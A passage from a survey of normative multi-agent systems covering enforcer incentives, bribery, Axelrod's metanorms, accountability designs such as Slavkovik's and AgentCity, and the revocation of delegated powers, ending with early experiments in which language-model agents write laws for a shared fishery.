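Game-theoretic work on normative systems calls this decision a *violation game*, in which an agent predicts how the system will react to a violation. In a *norm creation game*, a legislator anticipates the agent's reasoning before issuing the norm. A legislator that knows the probability is only 0.1 can foresee that sellers will ignore a sanction of 50. It can raise the sanction above 100 or improve detection. If it can do neither, it should expect the norm to fail.

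Both games treat the probability of a sanction as given, but it depends on what an enforcer chooses to do. Sellers therefore have to predict the actions of Boella and van der Torre's defender agents, who have their own aims. The numbers here are not from Boella and van der Torre, whose theory is qualitative, but they make the chain of predictions easier to follow.

Suppose that a defender loses 2 by pursuing a late seller and gains nothing. A self-interested defender lets the seller go. The seller expects this, so it ships late even though the sanction for lateness is 50 and the defender sees every parcel. The centre can change this by adding a procedural norm that obliges the defender to pursue violations. If the centre detects an ignored violation with probability 0.2 and then penalises the defender 20, the defender loses 4 on average by ignoring a violation and only 2 by pursuing it. The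 defender therefore pursues violations, and the seller, expecting this, ships on time.

Boella and van der Torre note that legal theorists first discussed procedural norms for people such as legislators, lawyers and police officers. The centre could pay the defender a fee of 3 for every sanction, which would more than cover the cost of the work. But the defender would then also have a reason to sanction sellers who shipped on time.

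### Enforcers with no motives of their own

Brafman and Tennenholtz, in *On Partially Controlled Multi-Agent Systems*, avoid the problem of motivation by having the designer program the enforcers. In their scenario, robots from several designers share a warehouse and must put tools back after using them. A new designer, under pressure to deliver better performance, builds a robot that leaves tools wherever it last used them. The warehouse's designer cannot reprogram this robot but controls some of the others and programs them to punish violations. Everyone knows about this punishment and knows that nobody can change the punishers' behaviour. A rational designer therefore has no reason to build a robot that breaks the rule, and if the deterrent works, the punishers never have to act.

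Brafman and Tennenholtz calculate how many punishers the designer needs. Agents meet in random pairs and play a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and −5 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the other gets −10. The rule is to cooperate, and punishers defect against anyone who has broken it.

An agent that breaks the rule gains 8 if it meets an ordinary law-abiding agent (10 instead of 2) and loses 7 if it meets a punisher (−5 instead of 2). Breaking the rule stops being worthwhile when there are more than eight punishers for every seven ordinary law-abiding agents, so punishers must make up more than half of the law-abiding population. A harsher punishment lowers the share of punishers needed. If a violator lost 80 instead of 7 on meeting a punisher, more than one punisher for every ten ordinary agents would be enough.

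The share of punishers needed also depends on the rule. Brafman and Tennenholtz change the game so that each agent gets 0 when both cooperate. The total payoff is then 0 whether one or both cooperate, so a designer who wants the highest total could choose either outcome as the rule. A violator averages 10 against agents who follow the cooperative rule, but only 2.5 against agents who follow the unequal one, if agents play both of its roles equally often. By Brafman and Tennenholtz's condition, punishers must make up more than two-thirds of the agents a violator might meet under the cooperative rule, and more than one-third under the unequal one.

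In this game a punisher loses less by defecting against a violator than by continuing to cooperate, so even a selfish agent might be willing to punish. In other games a selfish agent might refuse, because Brafman and Tennenholtz's method chooses the punishment that minimises the violator's payoff and ignores the punisher's. They also assume that punishers can observe violations or receive reports of them, and that punishers never malfunction. They therefore show how many reliable enforcers a system needs, but a centre that delegates to agents with their own goals still has to make those agents reliable.

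### The price of an honest enforcer

Return to the marketplace, and suppose the defender has caught a late seller. The seller will pay up to 50 to escape a sanction of 50, and letting the seller go saves the defender 2 in work. The defender can therefore gain as much as 52 by taking a bribe. If the centre catches a corrupt defender with probability 0.2, its penalty *F* deters the largest possible bribe only if

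0.2 × *F* > 52, so *F* > 260.

The defender's penalty has to be more than five times the seller's, even though the seller gained only 10 by breaking the norm. The earlier penalty of 20 was enough to make the defender work instead of staying idle, but it is far too small once the seller can pay the defender.

The centre can lower the required penalty by punishing both sides. If the seller also has to pay the original sanction whenever the centre discovers the bribe, the seller expects to lose another 10 and will offer at most 40. A penalty above 210 is then enough.

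A penalty that is too small to stop bribery can still protect the norm. With a penalty of 200, the defender refuses any bribe below 38. A seller who thinks the defender has a 0.3 probability of catching it therefore expects to pay at least 11.4 for shipping late, which is more than the 10 it would gain. The expected bribe deters the seller as a sanction would, although the money goes to the defender. In this example, any penalty above about 177 keeps sellers compliant, provided that they know the defender's price.

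All these figures assume that somebody catches corrupt defenders with probability 0.2. If the centre gives that job to an inspector, a defender facing a penalty of 260 will pay up to 260 for the inspector's silence. Suppose the inspector also saves 2 by not acting, and a second inspector catches corruption in the first with probability 0.2. To deter the first inspector from taking the bribe, the penalty must exceed 262 ÷ 0.2 = 1,310. Under the same assumptions, the second inspector's penalty must exceed (1,310 + 2) ÷ 0.2 = 6,560.

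Each new level multiplies the penalty by about five, because each checker catches corruption one time in five. If each checker caught it half the time, the penalties would roughly double at each level, from 104 to 212 to 428. Either way, they soon exceed anything the agent has to lose. Removing Bob from the system, for example, deprives him only of what he would have earned by staying.

### Axelrod's metanorms

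A different response is to have the same agents watch both violators and one another. The political scientist Robert Axelrod tested this idea with computer simulations in *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986). In his definition, a norm exists to the extent that people usually act in a certain way and often punish those who don't. This requires no explicit rule, and no agent in the simulations holds an office. The results are therefore relevant to whether agents have a reason to enforce norms, but not to how a grant of authority works.

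In the *norms game*, each of 20 players gets four chances to defect, for instance by cheating in an exam. A defector gains 3 points, and every other player loses 1. Each of the others sees the defection with a probability that varies from one opportunity to the next. A player who sees it can punish the defector, who then loses 9 points, while the punisher loses 2.

Two traits determine what a player does. *Boldness* is the highest risk of being seen at which the player will still defect, and *vengefulness* is the probability that the player punishes a defection it sees. After each generation, players with higher scores leave more copies of their traits, and occasional random mutations introduce new combinations. Axelrod ran the game five times for 100 generations each.

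The score of one player, whom Axelrod calls Lee, shows why enforcement is a poor strategy. Lee gained 3 by defecting once but lost 9 when another player punished the defection. Lee lost another 36 to other players' defections and 18 by punishing nine of those defections, for a total of −60. Lee would have scored −42 without punishing anyone, and the benefit of those punishments would have gone mainly to the other players.

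Of the five runs, one ended with almost no boldness and moderate vengefulness, two with little of either, and two with high boldness and almost no vengefulness. Axelrod explained these as stages of the same process. Boldness falls first, because enough players punish defection to leave defectors worse off. Vengefulness then falls, because punishing leaves the punisher worse off and brings no direct benefit. Once few punishers remain, bold players can defect safely, and the norm collapses.

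In the *metanorms game*, players can also punish anyone who sees a defection and lets it pass. As before, the punished player loses 9 points and the punisher loses 2. Axelrod gives an example from the early 1980s, when the United States asked its allies to stop supplying parts for a Soviet gas pipeline. The allies refused, and the United States imposed sanctions on foreign companies that defied the ban. In all five runs of the game, vengefulness rose, boldness fell and a norm against defection took hold. Axelrod concluded that metanorms can make a norm self-policing, provided that players are vengeful enough at the start.

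The mechanism can enforce bad norms as well as good ones. Another of Axelrod's examples is a lynch mob in Texas in 1930 that burned down a courthouse to kill a prisoner inside. When a bystander called the fire a shame, someone knocked him down with a bottle.

Axelrod also considers reasons to enforce that don't require a metanorm. Some people believe in a norm so strongly that they enjoy punishing those who break it. A large player may deal with so many others that it gains from deterring future violations. Refusing to trade with someone who breaks promises can punish them without any loss to the person who refuses. The law gives particular people, such as inspectors, police officers and judges, incentives to find and punish violations. Of these, the law is the closest to delegated enforcement, but Axelrod did not include it in the simulations.

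### Why the result did not last

Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, rebuilt both of Axelrod's games and ran each 1,000 times for up to a million generations, which he could not have done with the computers of 1986. They confirmed that the norm almost always collapses without metanorms. With metanorms, almost every run had established the norm after 100 generations, as Axelrod found, but the norm usually collapsed later. They then changed the metanorms game in several ways.

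| Change to the metanorms game | Result |
|---|---|
| Mutations ten times rarer | The norm collapsed much sooner, and the collapse was more stable |
| Both costs of punishing non-punishers cut to a tenth | The norm collapsed quickly and did not recover |
| Parents chosen by comparing random pairs of players | The norm collapsed quickly |
| Gain from defecting raised from 3 to 10 | The norm held in almost every run |

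The collapse begins once the norm has succeeded in making boldness very low. Players then defect only when others are very unlikely to see them. A player who does see a defection can safely ignore it, because others are just as unlikely to notice that it went unpunished. Players now lose more by punishing than they save, so forgiving players do better and leave more copies. As vengefulness falls, players also punish non-punishers less often, and eventually bold players do better again.

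Chance adds to the problem. If nobody defects for a while, vengefulness has no effect on anyone's score and can drift in either direction. By the time somebody defects, there may be too few punishers left to respond. Raising the gain from defecting helped because it kept a few violations happening, so players who failed to punish continued to suffer for it.

Galan and Izquierdo argue that Axelrod's penalties were extreme. A player could gain at most 3 in a round by defecting, but could lose up to 3,078 for failing to punish others. They thought their smaller penalties were more realistic, since people may grumble at a colleague who arrives late but seldom at those who don't complain about it.

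They also found that the starting level of vengefulness, which Axelrod thought important, makes no difference in the long run, because mutation can eventually take the population from any state to any other. *Axelrod's metanorms models*, a mathematical note on the simulations, points out that the starting level would matter without mutation, because a population in which every player had the same strategy would keep it forever. A designer who can fix the enforcers' behaviour, as Brafman and Tennenholtz's designer does, can prevent this kind of decay, but agents that copy whatever has worked best for others remain exposed to it.

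### Are two kinds of vengefulness better than one?

In Axelrod's game, a single trait determines how often a player punishes defectors and how often it punishes non-punishers. Axelrod suspected that the system would unravel without this link, because players could stop punishing non-punishers and later stop punishing defectors too. *The evolution of metanorms* (Prietula and Conway, 2009) split the trait in two and let each part evolve separately in 100 runs of 1,000 generations. The norm survived, even though the readiness to punish non-punishers settled about 40 per cent lower than in the linked version.

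Galan and Izquierdo had thought a lasting norm unlikely without the link, since players could follow the norm and leave enforcement to others. The two studies don't settle the question, because Galan and Izquierdo's longest runs were a thousand times longer than the other study's, and many of the collapses they observed came late. Prietula and Conway also list the probability of detecting a non-punisher separately from that of detecting a defector. If the two probabilities vary independently, a player who ignores a well-hidden defection may still be easy to catch, which would remove one route to collapse.

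Prietula and Conway's results for unequal groups are more worrying for a centre that delegates enforcement. A strong group of 20 and a weak group of 10 could each defect against the other. Punishment by a weak player reduced a strong defector's payoff by only 3, while punishment by a strong player reduced a weak defector's by 9. Players could punish non-punishers only within their own group. When a single trait governed punishing both defectors and non-punishers, neither group established a norm against defection. When the traits were separate, the weak group largely stopped defecting, while the strong group kept defecting with impunity. They describe this as a norm against *others* defecting. If enforcers are more powerful than the agents they police, leaving them to discipline one another may make them better at controlling everyone else without making them obey the norm themselves.

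### Where the checking can stop

A centre can end the chain of checkers by doing the last check itself or by programming agents to do it. A marketplace's owner already has a reason to check, since buyers may leave if enforcement fails, but checking takes a lot of work. If the owner can re-examine only 2 per cent of the defender's cases, even a perfect audit requires a penalty above 52 ÷ 0.02 = 2,600 to deter the largest bribe. The owner should audit defenders directly where possible, because each inspector in between is another agent who could be bribed. Relying on the owner's checks also means relying on the owner's honesty, which nobody inside the system checks.

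Mutual monitoring doesn't need an incorruptible agent at the top, but in the simulations it seems to weaken when violations become rare. The centre could occasionally stage violations to give enforcers something to catch and to reveal which of them had stopped looking. Galan and Izquierdo do not propose this, but their result with the stronger temptation suggests the idea. Collusion is harder to prevent. Real enforcers who check one another every week could agree to overlook each other's failures, which would save each of them work. The simulations leave out this possibility because their players cannot make agreements or even tell one another apart.

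Assigning the steps of enforcement to different agents makes it harder to sanction an innocent seller, because several agents have to make the same mistake or join the same plot. But it can also help a guilty seller escape through bribery. If a sanction requires a detector, an evaluator and an executor, the seller has to bribe only one of them and can choose the cheapest.

Giving two defenders the same job has the opposite effect. If both see the late parcel and either can impose the sanction, the seller has to bribe both, and will still pay no more than 50 in total. Suppose that each defender saves 2 by not acting and that the centre catches each corrupt defender with probability 0.2. The seller then cannot offer both defenders enough if the penalty is above 135, whereas with one defender the penalty had to be above 260. However, the centre pays for twice the work, and honest sellers face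 two agents who might accuse them falsely. Someone other than the two defenders must still discover one bribe in five.

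## Holding delegated authority to account and withdrawing it

Once a defender is found to have taken a bribe, the centre may want to hear the defender's explanation before choosing a penalty. Sellers may want wrongful sanctions reversed, and somebody has to decide whether the defender keeps its powers. If the defender also made norms, the centre must decide whether those norms remain in force.

### What accountability requires

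A delegate is accountable to someone if it must explain to them how it used its authority and they can respond. They might accept the explanation, penalise the delegate, reverse the decision, amend the norm or withdraw the delegate's authority.

This is more than traceability, which means only that someone can establish who did what, and more than liability to sanction. Suppose a marketplace's judge rules that a courier strike does not excuse a late parcel. If a log shows which agent made the ruling, the ruling is traceable. If the operator fines the judge 20 each time it reverses one of the judge's rulings, the judge is liable to sanction. But the operator could keep the log and impose the fines without asking why the judge ruled as it did. It then couldn't tell a careless judge from one that correctly applied a badly written norm.

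A delegate can be accountable upward, to the centre that granted its authority, or downward, to the agents it governs, and it can have one kind of accountability without the other. For example, an enforcer that collects many fines may fully satisfy the marketplace operator while owing no explanation to the sellers who paid them.

### Accounts owed to the centre

Slavkovik and colleagues call an agent accountable to an institution if the institution can impose norms on it and sanction it. This definition covers only liability to sanction, but the system they design also collects the agent's reasons and considers them when deciding how to respond. The system handles any agent that breaks a norm, so a centre could use it for delegates that break the procedural norms of their office.

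The design separates monitoring, assessment and response. A monitor identifies which norms applied and which of them the agent broke. A classifier then identifies the type of violation, and a final stage applies the institution's response to that type. Every observed event has a record containing the evidence, an account of what happened and any argument the agent offers.

The design also separates the norms from the enforcement policy, which sets the sanctions and determines which arguments the institution accepts. If the policy excuses a violation, the record still shows that the agent broke the norm.

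Slavkovik and colleagues define disobedience as intentional violation and distinguish four types. The table's third column extends their examples to a marketplace enforcer with a duty to fine every late seller.

| Type | Their example | An enforcer doing the same | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct disobedience | A driverless taxi speeds on an empty road to arrive sooner | Ignores a late parcel to save work | Sanction the agent and check whether monitoring needs to improve |
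| Norm exception | The taxi speeds because its passenger is in a medical emergency | Spares a seller whose parcel a flood delayed | Record the violation but waive or reduce the sanction |
| Civil disobedience | Activists post banned images of breasts to argue that breastfeeding and cancer checks are not explicit content | Openly refuses to fine sellers on remote islands, argues that the deadline is unfair to them and accepts a penalty | Sanction the agent and record the protest for a review of the norm |
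| Trolling | A car always speeds because its owner wants to show that fines don't matter to the rich | Openly refuses to fine anyone, gives no reason and boasts that it can afford the penalty | Sanction the agent, exclude the case from reform and perhaps review the sanction |

If an agent violates a norm unintentionally and has an acceptable excuse, such as not knowing about the norm, the institution usually softens its response and considers whether it should explain its norms better.

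Slavkovik and colleagues regard disobedience as a possible sign that a normative system no longer serves its purpose. Civil disobedience is especially informative because the agent breaks the norm in public, explains why the norm should change and accepts the sanction. An agent that was only trying to avoid the norm would have little reason to do this. The enforcer in the example sees every late parcel from the islands, so it may learn that the deadline is unworkable long before the operator does. The institution still applies the sanction by default, because the norm remains in force until somebody changes it. The protest is a reason to review the norm, though the protester may turn out to be wrong.

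### False reasons and misjudged critics

The design relies on what agents say about their motives, so a violator has a reason to lie. Suppose the taxi was speeding to save time but claims that its passenger was having a heart attack. The institution waives the sanction only if it validates the justification and the policy permits a waiver. To be validated, the claim must at least be relevant to the violation, fit the recorded account and not conflict with reliable evidence. If the hospital has no record of the passenger, the claim fails. The classifier then treats the case as direct disobedience, its default for any violation that fits no other type.

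However, a lie may succeed if nobody can contradict it, and the classification rules add no penalty if it fails. Suppose the fine is 50 and 40 per cent of false emergency claims go undetected. An honest violator pays 50, while a liar pays 30 on average. Making lying unprofitable would require an extra penalty of more than 33 for each claim found to be false. But a truthful taxi whose evidence was lost or wrong would also pay that penalty, so the institution should reserve it for claims that the evidence contradicts, not those that merely lack support.

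An agent gains little by pretending to protest a norm. A taxi that falsely claims to oppose the speed limit still pays the fine, and its only gain is an entry in the reform record. A group that wanted to remove a useful norm might accept the fines to get its protests recorded, so reviewers should examine the arguments instead of counting protests.

The opposite error is to treat a sincere critic as a troll. The rules make this hard to do by accident. To classify an agent as a troll, the institution needs all of the following:

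- The agent has publicly declared the violation.
- The institution has confirmed that the agent offered no argument.
- There are positive signs of trolling, such as boasting or repeated provocation.
- There is evidence that the agent wanted the sanction for its own sake.

A critic that has explained its objection does not meet the second condition, however irritating its campaign. But the institution fills in the record, so an enforcer that dislikes the criticism could enter "no argument offered". It could also accept that the critic gave an explanation but refuse to validate it. The case then becomes direct disobedience, which is enough to keep the protest out of the review without calling the critic a troll.

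The records help to expose such abuse if somebody reviews them. The institution must store its reasons for amending a case and record any later change of type, so a reviewer could find an enforcer that rejects every criticism of its own conduct. But Slavkovik and colleagues assume that the institution is infallible once it has classified a violation, and leave a process for contesting its decisions to future work. They also leave out whistleblowing. Their rules require a civil disobedient to make a public declaration, so an agent that anonymously leaked evidence against an enforcer would not qualify. Unless the policy accepted a justification, the leak would count as direct disobedience and nobody would open a review.

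### Accounts owed to the governed

A critic has a better chance if enforcers answer to the agents they police. The political economist Elinor Ostrom found such arrangements in communities in Spain, Switzerland, Japan and the United States that managed shared resources without privatising them or handing them to a central authority. In 1990 she set out eight design principles that distinguished the institutions that lasted. One is that people affected by the everyday rules take part in choosing and changing them. Another is that those who monitor the resource and its users are accountable to the users or are users themselves.

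Other principles are that sanctions should start small and increase, and that disputes should be quick and cheap to resolve. Ostrom also distinguished three levels of rules. Operational rules govern the use of the resource, collective-choice rules govern how people select operational rules, and constitutional rules determine who may make collective choices and how. The higher levels are harder to change, so people can argue about the lower ones in a stable setting.

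In *Axiomatisation of Socio-Economic Principles for Self-Organising Institutions*, Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis turned six of the eight principles into rules for software agents, using the Event Calculus, a logic for working out which facts hold after a series of events. Each institution has a head who allocates the resource, a gatekeeper who admits and excludes members, and a monitor who reports members for taking too much. The members vote on how the head allocates the resource, and the head has a duty to declare the result the votes support.

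The head can appoint only a member as monitor. This satisfies Ostrom's principle because the monitor is then a user, who suffers like everyone else if the resource runs out. However, the monitor is not accountable to the other members, who cannot demand an explanation from it or dismiss it. A sanctioned member can appeal only to the head, which also imposed the sanction. A successful appeal lowers the member's sanction level and offence count by one each.

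The two methods of exclusion show how downward accountability can limit a power. Under the discretionary method, the gatekeeper has the power to exclude any member but is permitted to do so only once the member's sanctions have reached a set level. Excluding a member earlier is forbidden but valid. Under the jury method, the gatekeeper has the power to exclude a member only if the members have voted for it, so an exclusion without a vote is void. An institution could extend the jury method to its monitors, giving members a way to remove any monitor they no longer trusted.

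### What the simulations tested

Pitt and colleagues simulated 100 members and 20 outsiders sharing a pool of up to 10,000 units. The average member asked for 50 units in 90 per cent of the time steps. The pool's refill rate changed every 50 steps, so an institution that took too much in lean periods would empty it. They ran each version 100 times and measured how long the institutions lasted and how much of the resource the agents obtained, out of a theoretical maximum of about 2,002,000 units over 500 steps.

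In every version, half of the outsiders stole from the pool. In some versions, half of the members were also prepared to take up to 20 per cent more than their allocation, and 5 per cent of the members took the wrong amount by mistake. Each row of the table adds a principle to the row above it, except where the members' behaviour changes.

| Members' behaviour | Principles in use | What happened | Units obtained |
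|---|---|---|---|
| All comply | Guarded boundaries and an allocation method | Most pools ran dry after about 140 steps, but a fifth of institutions lasted more than twice as long | 780,000 |
| All comply | Voting added | Every institution survived | 1,993,000 |
| Half cheat, some make mistakes | Same as above | Four-fifths of pools ran dry before step 140, the rest soon after step 300 | 765,000 |
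| Half cheat, some make mistakes | Monitoring added, with exclusion for a first offence | Very few pools ran dry, but institutions lost far more than 50 members | 1,000,000 |
| Half cheat, some make mistakes | Graduated sanctions added | No pool ran dry, and many more members stayed | 1,537,000 |
| Half cheat, some make mistakes | Appeals added | Very few pools ran dry, and even more members stayed | 1,581,000 |

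Voting made the largest difference, but the comparison does not isolate the benefit of participation. Members voted at every step. In the version without voting, an outside authority chose the allocation method by the same process, but only once every 50 steps. Pitt and colleagues say this version failed because the authority could not respond quickly. An authority that reviewed the method at every step might have done as well as the voters.

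Excluding members for a first offence saved the pool but expelled many who had made an honest mistake. Under graduated sanctions, a member lost access for 5 steps after a first offence, 10 after a second and 15 after a third, and only then faced exclusion. This gave cheats a chance to reform and made the penalty for mistakes less severe. Appeals spared more innocent members, but the head upheld an appeal whenever nobody had reported the member in the previous 30 steps, so some cheats also escaped punishment.

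Monitoring members used a lot of resources. At the higher rate, the monitor checked 10 per cent of members at each step, and each check used 50 units. With 100 members, monitoring therefore used 500 units a step, compared with average requests of 4,500. Where half of the members cheated and nobody made mistakes, agents obtained 1,306,000 units in total with this monitoring and 606,000 without it. Where every member complied, the same monitoring emptied every pool before step 150 and cut the total from 1,987,000 units to 405,000. Checking only 1 per cent of compliant members left the total at 1,829,000. A centre that doesn't know how honest its agents are cannot tell in advance which rate is better.

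The simulations by Pitt and colleagues support checking members, starting with mild sanctions and allowing appeals. They cannot show whether a monitor that answers to the members behaves better than one that does not, because the simulated monitor never lied or neglected its work. The simulations also left out one of the principles, on nested institutions, and satisfied another, on freedom from outside interference, simply by having no outside government. Pitt and colleagues' conclusion that the principles are necessary and sufficient for lasting electronic institutions is therefore too strong.

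### Separation of powers in AgentCity

Pitt and colleagues give the head several jobs, including sanctioning members and hearing their appeals. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes dividing such authority between agents, software and people, in an economy where agents with different owners work together and no company controls all of them. The system runs on a blockchain, a shared public ledger that is hard to alter. Its rules are smart contracts, which are programs on the ledger that run exactly as written.

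Agents vote on how to divide up a job. One agent proposes a division, and at least five must sponsor the proposal before it goes to a debate. The agents then rank all the options, and the vote counts only if 60 per cent take part. A program checks the winning option against the system's constitution, and an official called the Codifier turns it into a contract by filling in a standard template. Agents can set budgets, deadlines and quality thresholds in this way, but people write the voting procedure and the rules the system uses to judge agents' performance.

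Agents bid for tasks, and contracts executed by software control every economically significant action the agents take while doing the work. Before anyone evaluates the result, the agent must submit a cryptographic fingerprint of its activity log. If the agent later altered the log, the fingerprint would no longer match. The public record shows the contracts and which service performed which task under what terms, but not the agents' reasoning or the services' inner workings.

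People adjudicate cases. Every agent has a human owner, who also owns any tool or sub-agent the agent creates. An Override Panel of at least five people can freeze agents, order sanctions and amend the constitution. Nobody may judge a case involving their own agents, and a two-thirds majority can take money that a corrupt adjudicator has deposited as security.

The ledger and the ownership chain provide traceability, and the owner's deposit provides liability to sanction. Accountability depends on the Panel understanding the evidence and judging it fairly. Ruan and Zhang assume that enough adjudicators are competent and act in good faith, and acknowledge that otherwise the process becomes a rubber stamp.

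AgentCity's central claim is that if each agent answers to its owner, the group's behaviour will come to reflect what people want. But an agent can serve its owner faithfully while harming everyone else. In Pitt and colleagues' simulation, an agent that took 20 per cent too much could have been doing exactly what its owner wanted. AgentCity makes the owner pay for such abuse, but like any sanction, this deters only abuse worth less to the owner than the expected loss. The Panel can freeze all of an owner's agents, but an owner willing to bear the loss can carry on until somebody detects the abuse.

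The design also gives considerable influence to officials that it treats as trustworthy. An agent called the Regulator supplies the evidence before each debate, and another, the Speaker, runs it. Both have limited powers and leave public records, but Ruan and Zhang do not analyse what would happen if one of them were compromised. A separate program looks for voting blocs by comparing agents' rankings, and the system delays a proposal if a suspected bloc has a decisive share of the vote. Small producers with a genuine common interest might also rank the options alike, so the Panel would have to distinguish conspiracies from shared grievances, much as Slavkovik and colleagues' classifier has to distinguish trolls from critics.

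All of this is still a proposal. Ruan and Zhang report only a pilot with five agents and mock contracts, which showed that the planned experiment was feasible. The main experiment, still in progress when they wrote, will compare four versions of the system in 40 runs with 200 agents each. A program with fixed decision rules will replace the human adjudicators, so even a good result would not show that people could keep up with the cases or judge them consistently.

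### Taking a power back

When an account is unsatisfactory, the centre can temporarily withdraw the delegate's authority. In Pitt and colleagues' system, a sanctioned member loses the power to request resources until the head resets its sanction level. AgentCity can automatically freeze an agent whose behaviour looks abnormal, and the Panel then reviews the case. Suspension suits urgent cases because it limits the damage before anyone has established what happened, and the centre can reverse it if the delegate is found innocent.

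Permanent withdrawal is simplest if powers belong to roles. An agent that stops being the monitor can no longer make valid reports, and its successor can make them immediately. If the power belongs to a named agent, somebody needs a power to delete it. In the model by Oren, Luck and Miles, a centre that grants a power without keeping or creating a general power to delete it has no valid way to take it back. The centre also has to deal with the delegate's practical ability to act, since a dismissed official who still has the official stamp can use it to deceive people.

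Delegates may have passed their powers on before the centre withdraws them. Suppose the centre gives Alice the power to set shipping deadlines, and she validly gives the same power to Bob. In Oren, Luck and Miles's model, Bob's power is a separate entry, so it remains when the centre deletes Alice's. This makes sense if Alice has retired and Bob is doing good work. If she sold him the power, the centre will want to remove his too. It can arrange this in advance by making Bob's power work only while Alice holds hers, but then a routine staff change could also disable the powers of everyone below her.

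Withdrawing every power that depends on a revoked one can also remove too much. Governatori and Rotolo, in *Changing Legal Systems*, examine the same difficulty for norms. Suppose A is a fact, one rule derives B from A, and another derives C from B. Cancelling the first rule should remove both B and C. But if a third rule derives C directly from A, C should survive, and a procedure that deletes B and everything that follows from it would wrongly remove C.

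The same reasoning applies to powers, although Governatori and Rotolo do not discuss this case. If Bob passed his power to Charlie, and the centre also granted it to Charlie directly, Charlie should keep it when Alice and Bob lose theirs. To determine this, the centre needs a record of every grant, including who made it and on what authority, rather than just a list of who holds which powers.

### What happens to the norms already made

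Revoking a delegate's power does not repeal the norms the delegate has already made. If Alice set a one-day deadline before her dismissal, sellers remain bound by it until someone removes it. Lawyers distinguish two ways to remove a norm. *Abrogation* usually removes it from now on and leaves its past effects in place. *Annulment* treats the norm as though it had never been valid and cancels all its effects.

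Governatori and Rotolo illustrate the difference with a housing case. In 2006 one norm classes anyone with an annual income below €5,000 as needy, and another gives needy people the right to live in a council house for free. Rosa, a tenant added to their example here, earns €4,000 and moves into a council house. In 2007 an authority removes the first norm. New norms lower the income limit to €3,000 and entitle needy people to medical aid.

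| Question, asked in 2007 | The 2006 definition is annulled | The 2006 definition is abrogated |
|---|---|---|
| Was Rosa needy in 2006? | No | Yes |
| Does she have a right to the house? | No | Yes, jurists may argue |
| Is she entitled to medical aid? | No | No |

Annulment removes Rosa's status as a needy person, so she also loses her right to the house. With abrogation, Governatori and Rotolo note, jurists may want to preserve that right because Rosa acquired it while the old definition was in force. But her status as needy must not carry over into 2007, or she would qualify for medical aid despite earning more than the new limit. The direct effect of the old norm therefore stops while an indirect effect continues. In other cases, lawyers may want to preserve different effects, so a system can't handle every abrogation by keeping whatever was true on the day of the change.

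To represent these differences, Governatori and Rotolo use two timelines. One runs through successive versions of the legal system, and the other shows when the norms within each version apply. Annulling the definition in 2007 creates a 2007 version of the law in which the definition was not in force in 2006, but leaves the 2006 version unchanged. Special rules, whose conclusions are themselves rules, determine when such changes occur. For example, one might provide that if a court strikes down the definition, the definition is void from 2006 onwards.

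| Which version of the law? | Was the old definition in force in 2006, if later annulled? | Was it in force in 2006, if later abrogated? |
|---|---|---|
| The 2006 version | Yes | Yes |
| The 2007 version | No | Yes |

Keeping both versions matters for accountability. Suppose an official gave Rosa the house in 2006. Under the 2007 version, after an annulment, she had no right to it. But anyone judging the official should consult the 2006 version, under which the decision was correct. If the system overwrote its old norms, the official would seem to have broken the rules, and the evidence that could clear them would be lost.

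Governatori and Rotolo turned to this approach after finding that methods for revising a set of rules without reference to time handled retroactive changes badly. Rotolo (2010) later qualified this finding in *Retroactive Legal Changes and Revision Theory in Defeasible Logic*, showing that one such method can, under some restrictions, capture significant aspects of annulment and abrogation.

The centre should choose between annulling and abrogating a delegate's norm according to what went wrong. If Alice took a bribe to set the one-day deadline, annulling it lets the centre return the deposits of sellers who missed it. If the deadline was reasonable when she set it but couriers have since become slower, abrogation is fairer, because buyers and sellers planned around it in good faith. The centre can also combine the two, for example by cancelling the sanctions but letting completed sales stand.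 Neither method reverses physical or commercial losses. If Alice's deadline put a seller out of business for a month, the seller can recover its deposit but not the customers it lost, so the centre may also have to pay compensation.

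## Experiments in which AI agents write or enforce the rules

The agents in the simulations described so far followed strategies that a programmer had fixed, or copied the strategies that had scored best for others. Agents built on language models can also draft rules, in words or in code, and give reasons for voting against them. In 2026 several research groups let such agents govern one another, at least in part, and measured the results. The groups gave agents different jobs, but none of the five main experiments made an agent a judge or a police officer.

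| Experiment | Who wrote the rules? | Who judged violations? | Who applied sanctions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared fishery | The agents, by majority vote | A program | A program |
| Deliberation against evolution | The agents by vote, or an outside search | Nobody | Nobody, though agents could attack or punish each other in two of the games |
| Emergence World, first season | The designers, then the agents by vote | Nobody | Nobody |
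| Emergence World rebuilt with enforcement | The designers | A program, if an agent filed a report | A program |
| Cournot market | The designers | A program | A program |

### A fishery governed by code

In most earlier experiments on rule-making, the agents' rules had no direct effect. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) mentions NomicLaw, a system whose agents debated and voted on rules that were never carried out. In another system, agents sharing a fishery elected leaders, but each agent still decided for itself how much to catch.

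Rehm's GovSim-SelfGovern lets agents write laws that take effect. Five agents share a lake for up to 12 rounds. The fish left after each round's catch double, up to the lake's capacity. Each agent needs seven units of fish a round. An agent that falls short and has no savings starves and leaves the game permanently.

After fishing, the agents discuss the situation, and each may propose a law in the form of a short Python function. A law can change how much each agent may catch, the penalty for catching more, the agents' savings, the common treasury or the list of members. Before the agents vote, a program tests the law on a copy of the current state. It rejects laws that create resources from nothing, for example by paying every agent five units without a source, and laws that set an agent's catch limit too low to live on. The agent that proposed the law sees the error and can revise the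 law twice.

If the law passes this test, the agents vote on it after reading a one-sentence summary and a list of its immediate effects. A law that wins a majority runs automatically in every later round until the agents repeal or amend it. The agents therefore have legislative power but no part in enforcement. The limits on that power work like a norm template, because a law outside them never comes into force.

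Rehm tested eight models from four companies, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, with one model playing all five agents in each run. Each model played five times with lawmaking and five times without it at each of three levels of scarcity, for 40 runs per condition. Agents without lawmaking could still talk. A community counted as surviving if it lasted all 12 rounds and no agent starved, even if it had expelled members.

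| Lake's final capacity | Sustainable catch per round | Five agents' needs | Survived without laws | Survived with laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (abundance) | 50 | 35 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| 65 (duress) | 32.5 | 35 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 56 (fatal scarcity) | 28 | 35 | 0% | 2.5% |

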